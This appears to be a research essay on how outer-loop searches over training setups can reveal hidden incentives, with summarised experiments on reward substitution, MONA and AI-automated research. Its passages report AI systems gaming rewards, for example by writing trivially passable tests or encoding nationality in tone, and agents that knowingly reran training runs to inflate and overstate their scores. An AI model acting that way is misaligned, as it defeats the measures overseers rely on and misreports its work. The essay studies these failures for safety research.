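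With swapping, both unit tests gave nearly the same results as training without an outer loop, and Q-learning stopped cooperating. The exception was a population of 10 learners with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because copying quickly fills a small population with near-identical agents, so a cooperator may often take over an environment from a copy of itself.

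Swapping networks between copies of the simulated news site failed as a remedy, since it did not noticeably reduce the change in users when the networks had an outer loop. It mainly made learning harder for the networks without one. All copies of the site started with the same users, but the users changed in different ways, so a network that had learned to predict one audience could be wrong about the next.

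Developers can instead predict a recommender's influence before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model of users on records of their past behavior and used it to estimate how a new recommender would change their preferences. Developers can then penalize changes outside a range they consider safe, which could be based on how preferences would change without the recommender. The method worked in simulations, but unlike context swapping, it requires someone to decide which changes are safe.

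### Whether choosing settings is enough

The 2020 experiments don't show that choosing training setups alone has the same effect, because their outer loops copied or changed the networks' weights. Population-based training copies weights as well as settings, and when REINFORCE served as the outer loop, it adjusted the weights directly. On the news site, the outer loop only copied networks and tuned no settings. This limits what the results imply for most searches, which, as Krueger and colleagues note, have less control over the weights than population-based training does.

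In the prisoner's dilemma, the reward formula suggests that an outer loop would choose a learning rate close to zero if it tuned only that rate, ranked agents by final reward, and started every run from new random weights. New agents cooperate half the time on average, which earns −1/4 a round, while an agent with a high learning rate soon learns to defect and earns −1/2. The search would weaken the inner loop, but it couldn't make agents more cooperative than they were at the start, because it would discard the weights of any unusually cooperative agent.

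Other settings have more influence, especially the discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its value. With 0.99, it counts for about 37%. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) studies outer loops that adjust this factor during training. In a simple task that requires planning ahead, the factor started at 0.95, which was too low. Existing methods failed to raise it, and the agents stayed short-sighted. The cause was an error in the outer loss, which used estimates made for a shorter horizon to evaluate long-term results. After the error was corrected, the outer loop raised the factor and the agents learned to plan.

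In this case, the developers wanted the agents to plan ahead. But the outer loop changed how far ahead the agents planned by adjusting a single number, the discount factor, without selecting among trained weights. Developers who rely on short-sighted training for safety would have to keep the discount factor out of the search.

A longer horizon can also reveal an incentive to cheat. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote tests for a solution and earned a reward if the tests were correct. It then wrote the solution and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning counted both rewards when adjusting the first step. The alternative, called MONA, gave the same rewards but adjusted each step only for its own immediate reward.

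With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The models trained with MONA also tried writing such tests, but their training did not reinforce it. In the terms of the 2020 paper, the incentive was present under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning revealed it.

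Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods by hand and ran no outer loop, but their results show what a search would choose. A search that ranked the two setups by measured reward would keep ordinary reinforcement learning and reveal the incentive, while one that ranked them by performance on the separate tests would keep MONA. Neither choice requires copying weights. These results are the best evidence that selecting setups alone can reveal a hidden incentive, although they also show that the search adds no new danger for developers who already use long-horizon training.

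An experiment in a simulated game suggests why a search might lengthen an agent's horizon. The agent has to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one block and then pushing both blocks in. Fully short-sighted agents didn't learn this trick, while agents with a long enough horizon did. The short-sighted agents relied on a second reward that estimated how useful each move would be later. When Farquhar and colleagues made these estimates less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. A search could respond to poor estimates by lengthening the horizon until agents learn to cheat, though even with very noisy estimates, agents with the right horizon performed well without cheating.

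Short-sighted training also fails if the immediate reward depends on what happens later. In another task, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary based on the decision a fixed second model then made, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. An outer loop that rewrites rewards could therefore reveal an incentive without changing the horizon, for example by replacing an overseer's judgment with measured results.

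A short horizon isn't always safer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* describes a recommender that can get immediate clicks with misleading headlines. A longer horizon may remove this incentive, because disappointed users leave, but it can create an incentive to encourage addiction instead.

Companies run outer loops of this kind when they retrain and retune their recommenders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggested that these repeated adjustments might push systems toward whatever long-term manipulation most increases profits, even if each model trains only on short-term measures. Krueger also co-authored that paper. This is a conjecture, and outsiders can hardly test it because most popular platforms keep their recommenders secret.

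## How much optimization happens at each level

In evolution, learning within a life did far more optimization than selection between generations. Pessimists expect a similar imbalance in AI. One of Pope's three conditions for repeating the human jump is an inner optimizer billions of times more powerful than the outer one. But "optimization power" can mean several things. Pope counts a brain's updates in one argument and a developer's computing power in another, while Byrnes counts bits of information.

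A search over training setups can use a lot of compute while making few updates of its own. Suppose a developer trains 100 models under 100 different setups, for 10,000 steps each, and keeps the best setup. The search uses 100 times as much compute as a single run. Gradient descent makes a million updates across those runs, while the outer loop makes only one, the choice of setup, which conveys less than seven bits of information.

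### What a selection can convey

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Naming one candidate out of n takes log₂(n) such answers, which sets a limit on what an outer loop can learn by keeping only the winner:

information from keeping one candidate in n ≤ log₂(n) bits

| Selection | Most it can convey |
|---|---|
| Keep or discard one edit | 1 bit |
| Keep one candidate in 5 | 2.3 bits |
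| Keep one candidate in 25 | 4.6 bits |
| Keep one candidate in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Keep one candidate in 20,000 | 14.3 bits |

A search reaches the limit only if every candidate had the same chance of winning. Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments, so "discard" was nearly always the right guess. If p is the share of edits that the agent keeps, each decision conveys on average:

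−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 20/700, the formula gives 0.19 bits per experiment and about 131 bits for the whole search, far below the ceiling of 700. That is enough to store 16 characters of plain text. The same formula gives about 36 bits for the outer agent of Srikanth and colleagues, which had seven of its 99 rewrites accepted.

Larger searches receive more information from selection. Real and colleagues' program picked the best of 25 networks as a parent at each step, so over 20,000 networks its choices conveyed at most 93,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Natural selection also conveys little information at a time. If one newborn in four survives to breed, each survival conveys at most two bits about the animal's genes, and less in practice because survival depends partly on luck.

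A gradient contains a separate number for every weight. One training step on the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights changes all 13 billion, each in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. These changes aren't independent, because they all come from the same limited batch of text, so a better measure is how much information the batch contains. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, finding out which token came next conveys at most about 17 bits.

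Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares such limits with the size of GPT-4. Ord roughly estimates that the model had a trillion weights and trained on ten trillion tokens, which gives it the capacity to store about three bits per token. Nobody knows how much of that capacity training used. But even at one bit per token, gradient descent would have put ten trillion bits into the weights, about 100 million times the ceiling for Real and colleagues' search.

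An outer loop that receives only scores can therefore choose a learning process, but it can't specify in detail what a model will come to value. Ten bits are enough to pick one reward function out of 1,000, which may affect everything the model learns afterwards, but not to describe how the model should treat people in thousands of different situations. That detail has to come from the training data, the inner objective and whoever proposed the candidates.

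This supports the pessimists' claim that selection by outcomes shapes values only indirectly, but it doesn't support their expectation that the values will be bad, because the data and the inner objective may supply good ones. Human evolution was different, because a genome could not list everything a person should love and no developer chose what the person would read.

The limit also does not apply when the outer loop receives more than a score. AutoRL's agents read the model's answers during training, and a single page of answers contains thousands of bits. Agents could use this extra information to notice an unwanted goal and change the reward in response. AutoRL's agents mostly used it to fix the grading of mathematics problems.

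### Updates and computing power

Current searches make far fewer inner-loop updates per outer-loop step than evolution did. Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs, and the best run took 2,930 steps, so the inner loop made roughly 3,000 updates for each run the agents could learn from. Pope estimated that a human brain makes 1.2 billion updates per generation. The comparison is loose, because a gradient descent step uses a large batch of examples while a brain update uses only half a second of experience, but it would have to be off by a factor of several hundred thousand to close the gap.

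Comparing the levels by computing power takes more care, because an outer loop itself uses almost none. Comparing scores takes little computation, and nearly all the computing power in a search goes to inner loops whose weights are then discarded. The search resembles evolution in throwing away this learning. Pope doubted in 2023 that the tuning runs for GPT-4 had used as much computing power as the final run, and concluded that recovering everything learned in them would at most double the learning available.

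Later figures suggest that developers discard much more than this. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three AI companies spent on R&D computing with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. The last column below shows the total divided by the cost of the final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
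|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

For the OpenAI estimate, the research group Epoch AI took the company's total spending from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. It then estimated the cost of each released model. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The highest values give about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so an error in these assumptions is unlikely to reverse the result.

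The figures do not directly refute Pope. They cover a later period than GPT-4's development, and the remaining 90% of OpenAI's spending also paid for synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If tuning was at most about a ninth of that remainder, it cost no more than the final runs. Denain and Wu also warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy less computation.

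Even if all of the remainder counts as search, recovering it would give a developer about ten times as much learning. Pope's figure of twice as much was probably too low, but his comparison with evolution still holds, because a factor of ten is tiny next to a factor of a billion. Developers also keep the code and measurements from a discarded run, and sometimes text that the discarded model wrote, which can be used to train the next one.

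It is unclear whether the share of computing power used for final training runs is shrinking. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs with GPT-6. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that total also covers running models for customers.

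### Long chains of reasoning

Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought creates a larger disparity, one level further down. A model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on a problem and then receive a single reward for success or failure, which carries at most one bit. For an attempt of 100,000 tokens, this is at most 0.00001 bits per token, compared with three in Ord's calculation. Using a larger model doesn't increase the information in the reward. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* describes an argument by Yingru Li that training can gain at most log₂(B) bits from an attempt that receives a single combined score, where B is the number of attempts in a batch.

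This kind of training has some of the features that worry the pessimists. The model does a lot of work between rewards, and most of what it worked out is lost when the attempt ends, so the inner loop receives information almost as slowly as an outer loop that selects among finished runs. Developers can provide more information by grading intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

Yet reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and ten steps can be enough for a strong gain, according to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay's explanation, which it labels speculative, is that a reward conveys very little information but all of it concerns success, while most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to any particular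 task. For example, predicting a word in the middle of a solution seldom matters to whether the solution works.

Reinforcement learning works only when the model is already close to the rewarded behavior. It could not teach a model English from scratch, because every early attempt would fail and receive the same reward. Developers therefore train the model first on large amounts of text, then on examples that resemble the behavior they want. The essay adds that a small change in the weights of a large model can produce a large change in behavior.

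A reasoning model already has broad knowledge when it begins an attempt, so the reward only has to change which of its existing tendencies it acts on. The small number of bits the reward provides is therefore less reassuring than it seems. A few hundred bits can't specify a new set of values, but they may be enough to make a model act on a bad tendency it learned from its data. The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. If the reward contains a mistake, the bits train the model toward that mistake just as precisely.

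The same qualification applies to outer loops that start from a trained model, as AutoRL does. The candidates already have abilities and tendencies, so selection has to determine less about them.

### How strong automated search has become

Within a year, AI agents became much better at searching for improvements to training code. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

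The factor of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing models is more informative because they all started with the same code. People chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test covers the part of research that most resembles an automated outer loop.

A broader measure comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence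 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

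A test of whether agents can invent a training method on their own had a much weaker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to match a human discovery it has never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

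Fable 5 found no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also appeared to have copied its method from earlier work.

Both agents overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the better scores, although their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Rerunning can produce a higher score because training involves chance. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs of the same method will average about 1.5 standard deviations above that method's true mean. Keeping one run in ten still conveys up to 3.3 bits, but here the bits reflect luck and give no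 information about which method is better.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. The difficulty was therefore in implementing a known idea as well as in coming up with one. InnovationEval has so far used a single human discovery, so agents might do better or worse on others.

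### How all three results can be true

In Anthropic's speed test, an agent can time a change immediately, and a faster program is better. In InnovationEval, an agent has to think of a new method, use many chip-hours on each trial and distinguish a real gain from noise. The agent's 3,000 chip-hours allow far fewer informative trials, so it has to rely more on judgment about which ideas to test.

METR's estimate is for a company where people and AI systems work together. People can choose the direction and leave much of the execution to agents, so research can speed up even if no agent can do all of it. METR found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic likewise reports large remaining gaps in AI's ability to choose goals.

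An Anthropic experiment shows how well agents can do once people have chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The problem was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

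A very large speedup of one task can also have a modest effect on the whole, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share s of a project and becomes k times as fast, the project speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If writing and optimizing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 52 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The one-half share is hypothetical, and the result's resemblance to METR's figure is a coincidence. Anthropic has seen this effect in practice, since its agents now produce code faster than people can review it.

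Experiments are another limit, because a researcher who has ideas ten times as fast still has to test them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic would have to be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra also estimates that AI may be multiplying researchers' labor by about ten, and the figure is that high partly because easy improvements run out.

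Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use. Tadepalli's model gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and computing power for experiments 0.45, so doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this growth in computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

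On either account, the outer loop is getting stronger. This trend runs against the pessimistic argument, which relies on the assumption that learning within a model will outweigh the selection of setups. A stronger outer loop more quickly finds setups that raise its score, including some that do so in ways the developers did not intend.

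## Do learners come to pursue what the outer loop selects for?

An outer loop can select a reward that substitutes for the outer criterion. Pope and the pessimists disagree about how likely AI models are to pursue that reward even where it no longer serves the outer criterion. Researchers have studied this question since the early 1990s in small simulated worlds, where they can write down both the outer criterion and the reward and compare them.

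### The hungry-thirsty world

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the reward that makes a simulated agent fittest. The agent lives on a grid of six by six squares, which barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one life to the next but stay the same within a life. At each step, the agent can move, eat or drink, under these rules:

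- Eating ends hunger for one step.
- Drinking ends thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.
- A thirsty agent can't eat.

Fitness is the number of steps, in a life of 75,000, on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to it directly.

The agent never receives its fitness as a signal. It learns by Q-learning, here estimating how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers between −1 and 1 define a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of these functions, simulated many lives under each and averaged the fitness:

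best reward = the r that maximizes the expected fitness of a learner that lives under r

The search over r is the outer loop, fitness is the outer criterion, and Q-learning is the inner loop. The winning reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row rewards meals, which fitness also counts. But the agent is hungry most of the time, and on each hungry step it loses an extra 0.04 if it is also thirsty, a penalty that fitness does not include.

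For comparison, Singh and colleagues looked at reward functions that, like fitness, distinguished only between hungry and not hungry. Many other reward functions beat the best of these, and all of those included a penalty for thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell sharply on either side.

### Why a different reward can work better

The thirst penalty helps because the learner is limited. An agent that could foresee all the consequences of its actions would drink whenever drinking led to more meals, so no other reward could work better than fitness itself. A Q-learning agent starts with no information about the world and has to learn that drinking makes eating possible.

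This is hard to discover by chance. Food and water are at least five moves apart. An agent that walked straight from the water to the food in five moves would arrive before thirst returned about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it wandered and took 30 moves, it would arrive in time about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A young agent's drinks therefore seldom lead to meals, and an agent rewarded only for meals gets little evidence that drinking is useful.

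The penalty immediately gives the agent evidence that it should find the water, even before it has eaten anything. Each step into the future reduces a reward's value by 1% in this experiment, so being hungry and thirsty forever is worth −0.05 ÷ 0.01 = −5, while being hungry but never thirsty is worth −1.

A much larger penalty for thirst would keep the agent near the water. Under the best reward, the agent loses an extra 0.4 over ten thirsty steps, which is less than it gains from one meal. If the penalty were ten times as large, it would lose 4, and a trip to the food would rarely be worth the risk. The search found rewards that kept agents from being thirsty far more of the time, but those agents ate too rarely.

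The child in Hubinger and colleagues' stubbed-toe example has the same problem as the young Q-learner, and both do better with a reward for something more immediate than fitness. A more thorough search would therefore not have removed the difference between reward and fitness, but only found the best thirst penalty more precisely.

The same reasoning suggests that the difference should shrink for a language model that already knows that thirsty animals can't eat, because it would need less help from the reward. It might still need help with a task that takes days and produces a single result at the end.

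### Opening empty boxes

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put the food in two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent has to eat at once. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so it could not raise its fitness during that period. Even so, the best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent by only 0.01 on steps when a box was half open, compared with 0.05 on other steps. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open empty boxes. When food appeared, they immediately began collecting it at a nearly constant rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn where food came from.

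In the first half of their lives, these agents seem to pursue opening boxes as a goal in itself. That is roughly correct, since the reward for opening a box doesn't depend on finding food in it. Singh and colleagues compare this behavior to play and curiosity in animals, which may have evolved because they tend to be useful later.

### What a change in the world would do

The boxes began to contain food halfway through every life in the search, so the outer loop could prepare agents for this change. A harder test would change the rules after the search had ended. Singh and colleagues did not run such a test, but the four numbers in the hungry-thirsty reward are enough to work out what a new learner would have reason to do under the changed rules.

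Suppose that thirst no longer prevents eating. An agent that stands by the food and eats at every step eventually becomes thirsty, and from then on it receives 1.0 per step, the highest reward available. It has no reason to drink, and its fitness is as high as possible. The reward still includes a thirst penalty, which is now pointless but harmless.

If the food disappeared and each drink lowered fitness by one, the agent would still get more reward by drinking, because being hungry but not thirsty gives a reward of −1 and being both hungry and thirsty gives −5. The agent would keep drinking however long it lived, because it learns from reward and the harm affects only its fitness.

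A gap between the reward and the outer criterion can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on which connection the new environment breaks. The gap persists even for a learner that starts from scratch in the new environment (a fresh training run, in Pope's sense), so that learner can still learn the wrong thing from an outdated reward.

### Evolved evaluations

Singh and colleagues tried every candidate reward in turn. In an earlier simulation, David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) had let evolution shape what agents learn from. Their agents lived among plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and each had two small neural networks. An evaluation network judged how good the agent's situation was. Its weights came from the agent's parents and never changed during life. An action network chose the agent's moves, and it learned from changes in the evaluation:

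reward now = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

An agent would learn to approach whatever its inherited evaluation rated highly, whether nearby plants or nearby carnivores. Agents that learned to approach carnivores would probably leave few descendants.

In the original report, populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but the report gave no learning rates or statistical tests and did not fully describe the networks' inputs. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials of each kind. They measured how long it took for all the agents to die, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

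| Agents | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Random weights that never change | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning again did best, but it beat learning alone by only 60 steps, or 6%. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so their evaluations had not gone through selection. Much of the benefit of learning therefore seems not to have depended on evolved goals. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave it little time.

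Survival times are also a poor guide to what the agents valued. Two populations might last equally long, one because its agents seek food and the other because they like to sit in trees, where carnivores can't reach them. Telling them apart would require a world with different rules, and the rules of this one stayed fixed. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents whose networks they had replaced with short lists of weighted rules. With learning and evolution, these agents survived for 1,277 steps on average. Such rules may be easier to read than network weights, so a researcher might be able to check an evolved evaluation directly.

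### Learning that works against selection

An inner reward can also differ so much from what selection requires that agents unlearn the required behavior. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that decided when to mate. There was no explicit fitness score. Agents died if they ran out of energy, and they passed on their genes by having offspring. They had to learn which plants were poisonous, and their reward for most actions was the energy gained or lost.

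Each parent lost a third of its energy by mating, so the agents learned not to mate. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, although the average agent was only 1,000 steps old. After 15,000 steps, the population had nearly died out. A population that evolved without learning lasted only about 1,000 steps, because the agents didn't evolve to eat the right things quickly enough.

Griffioen and colleagues then gave mating a fixed reward that ignored the energy it used, and compared this reward to an orgasm. The population survived, even with a reward of zero, since almost every other action used energy.

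In a milder world, where agents could evolve to survive without learning, agents that also learned still mated less than agents that only evolved. Griffioen and colleagues think this is because the learners balanced eating and mating to collect the most reward, while evolution mainly favored reproduction.

The researchers chose the energy reward themselves, and evolution could not change it. They suggest putting the reward for mating into the genome so that evolution could find a good value. If evolution could also have changed the energy reward, it would probably have dropped it quickly, because the reward led to near-extinction. A search removes gaps between what learners pursue and what it selects for when those gaps lower its score. The thirst penalty survived because it raised the score, so a developer who looks only at scores would not notice a problem.

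### An instinct that learning could not remove

Grbic and Risi (2020) obtained a more encouraging result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*. Their agent starts in the middle of a square with four hazard zones and has to reach one of four goals. It can't see which goal is correct, so it has to find out from its reward, and it may enter a hazard while exploring.

The agent has two networks. A policy network learns during the agent's life, and an instinct network changes only through evolution. Both propose a movement, and the instinct network also decides how much of the policy's proposal to let through:

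movement = s × (policy's proposal) + (1 − s) × (instinct's proposal)

Here s is between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each direction. Suppose the policy outputs a step of 0.08 toward a hazard, while the instinct outputs −0.05 and sets s to 0.2. The result is 0.2 × 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.024, so the agent backs away.

The outer loop kept a population of 480 agents, used the best 10% as parents and made small random changes to their offspring. It evolved the instincts, the policy's starting weights and the policy's learning rate. Offspring did not inherit what a policy learned during its life. Fitness combined closeness to the goal with a penalty of 10 for each step in a hazard zone. The inner reward included the same penalty.

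| Agent | Hazard violations | Distance score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved starting weights and instincts | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved starting weights, no instincts | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| As in the first row, with instincts switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instincts, random starting weights | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.9 | −13.3 |

The agents with evolved instincts learned new goals while almost never entering a hazard. When Grbic and Risi switched the instincts off, violations rose from 0.05 to 8.6, so the instincts protected the agents. But they weren't enough to make an untrained policy safe. With random starting weights, there were still 33 violations, though this was fewer than half as many as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

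Agents that evolved without instincts entered the hazard zones just as rarely as agents with them, but usually by staying away from the goals. Their distance scores also varied widely between runs. Instincts mainly allowed agents to avoid the hazards and still reach the goals.

This outer loop produced learners that respected what it selected for while they learned something new, but the conditions were unusually good. The developers penalized the hazards with the same weight in the outer criterion and the inner reward, so selection could not favor one over the other. The hazards were also the same in every task. A developer who can name a danger in advance and penalize it at both levels has reason to expect that an outer loop will help.

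The experiment doesn't show whether the instinct network evolved to back away from hazards or from the four places where the hazards were. The network received the agent's coordinates as well as readings from hazard sensors, and both possibilities would give the same results as long as the hazards stayed in place.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that kind of test on an agent trained in the ordinary way, with no outer loop choosing its reward. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of a game level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level and often skipped the coin, although collecting it was exactly what the reward had been for. Better rewards would close the gap between the reward and the outer criterion, but a model can still learn a goal that merely coincides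 with the reward in training.

### Rewards and learning rules from recent searches

Recent searches use far larger models. When AutoRL fixed its crude grader for mathematical answers, it brought the reward closer to the outer criterion, the opposite of what happened with the thirst penalty.

The difference probably comes from the task. A program can check a mathematical answer as soon as the model writes it, so a reward for correct answers already gives frequent, direct feedback. An agent in the hungry-thirsty world may have to take dozens of steps before it finds out whether a drink was useful. If Singh and colleagues are right, searches should favor substitute rewards when a task's results come late or rarely, as in a long research project. AutoRL's experiments with mathematics provide little evidence about such tasks, and they don't show what a model would do if its reward conflicted with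 the developers' intentions.

Oh and colleagues' learning rule succeeded on new games, which is good evidence that a discovered rule can transfer. This may be because the rule receives the rewards of whatever game the agent is playing, so in a new game it can direct learning toward the new score. A fixed reward for not being thirsty has no such connection to fitness and can't adjust when the world changes.

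High scores in new games show that the rule works where the reward still measures what the researchers want, but they don't establish that the agents would pursue the score in every situation. VeLO's trouble with larger models was easier to detect because poor training lowers the score.

### Which outer loops can change the inner objective

Given these experiments, it seems useful to sort outer loops by what they can change. For example, a search that can only widen a network can't add a thirst penalty to the network's reward.

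| What the search may change | Effect on the inner objective | Risk of a new gap between the two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Width, number of layers, learning rate | None | Low |
| Optimizer that works on a fixed loss | None, but it can affect which solution training finds | Low to moderate |
| Discount factor or penalties within the loss | Changes the weight of its parts | Moderate |
| Mix of training data | Changes which behavior counts toward the loss | Moderate to high |
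| Loss, reward or a rule that sets training targets | Rewrites it | High |

The table's order is a rough judgment, and the outer criterion can matter more than a search's place in it. A reward search whose criterion includes the relevant dangers, as Grbic and Risi's did, may be safer than a data search that selects only for benchmark scores. The table covers only searches that leave the weights to training. Population-based training copies weights, and Krueger and colleagues found that this can change behavior even when the reward stays the same.

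The learning rate and how far ahead an agent plans can both be called "hyperparameters", which can obscure the difference between them, so developers should group settings by what they do.

Data is easy to overlook because the formula for the loss stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics and on conversations in which an assistant treats people well. If p is the share of mathematics, the inner objective is:

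L = p × (loss on mathematics) + (1 − p) × (loss on conversations)

A search that ranks models by their mathematics scores will tend to raise p. At p = 1, nothing in this stage of training maintains the assistant's manners. This can happen even though no one wrote a bad reward and each step of the search improved the score.

### An experiment for language models

Unlike simulated agents on a grid, which start with no knowledge, a language model has already learned a great deal about what people want before reinforcement learning begins. It might recognize that the reward is only a stand-in for its developers' intentions and follow those intentions when the two conflict, or it might learn to pursue the reward anyway. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by letting an outer loop choose a language model's reward and then breaking the connection between that reward and the outer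 criterion.

Programming would be a convenient subject. Let the outer criterion be the share of hidden tests that a finished program passes. During the search, suppose that models which often run the visible tests while they work also tend to write better programs. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Start many separate searches from the same language model. Each search chooses how much to reward the final result and how much to reward running the visible tests, and it ranks the choices by the outer criterion alone.
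2. Train a comparison group with a reward for the final result only, and a second group with rewards drawn at random from the same range.
3. Give all the finished models assignments in which running the visible tests does harm, for instance by deleting a customer's records. State this plainly in the instructions.
4. Measure how good the programs are and how often the models run the tests anyway.

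The main result would be:

excess pursuit = harmful test runs under searched rewards − harmful test runs under a reward for the final result

The quality of the programs matters because a model that writes bad code and ignores instructions may just be confused. If it writes good code, can explain that running the tests deletes records, and runs them anyway, it resembles the agent that ran skillfully past the coin. The group with random rewards would help show whether selection causes the problem or almost any additional reward does. Further training under a corrected reward would show how hard the habit is to remove.

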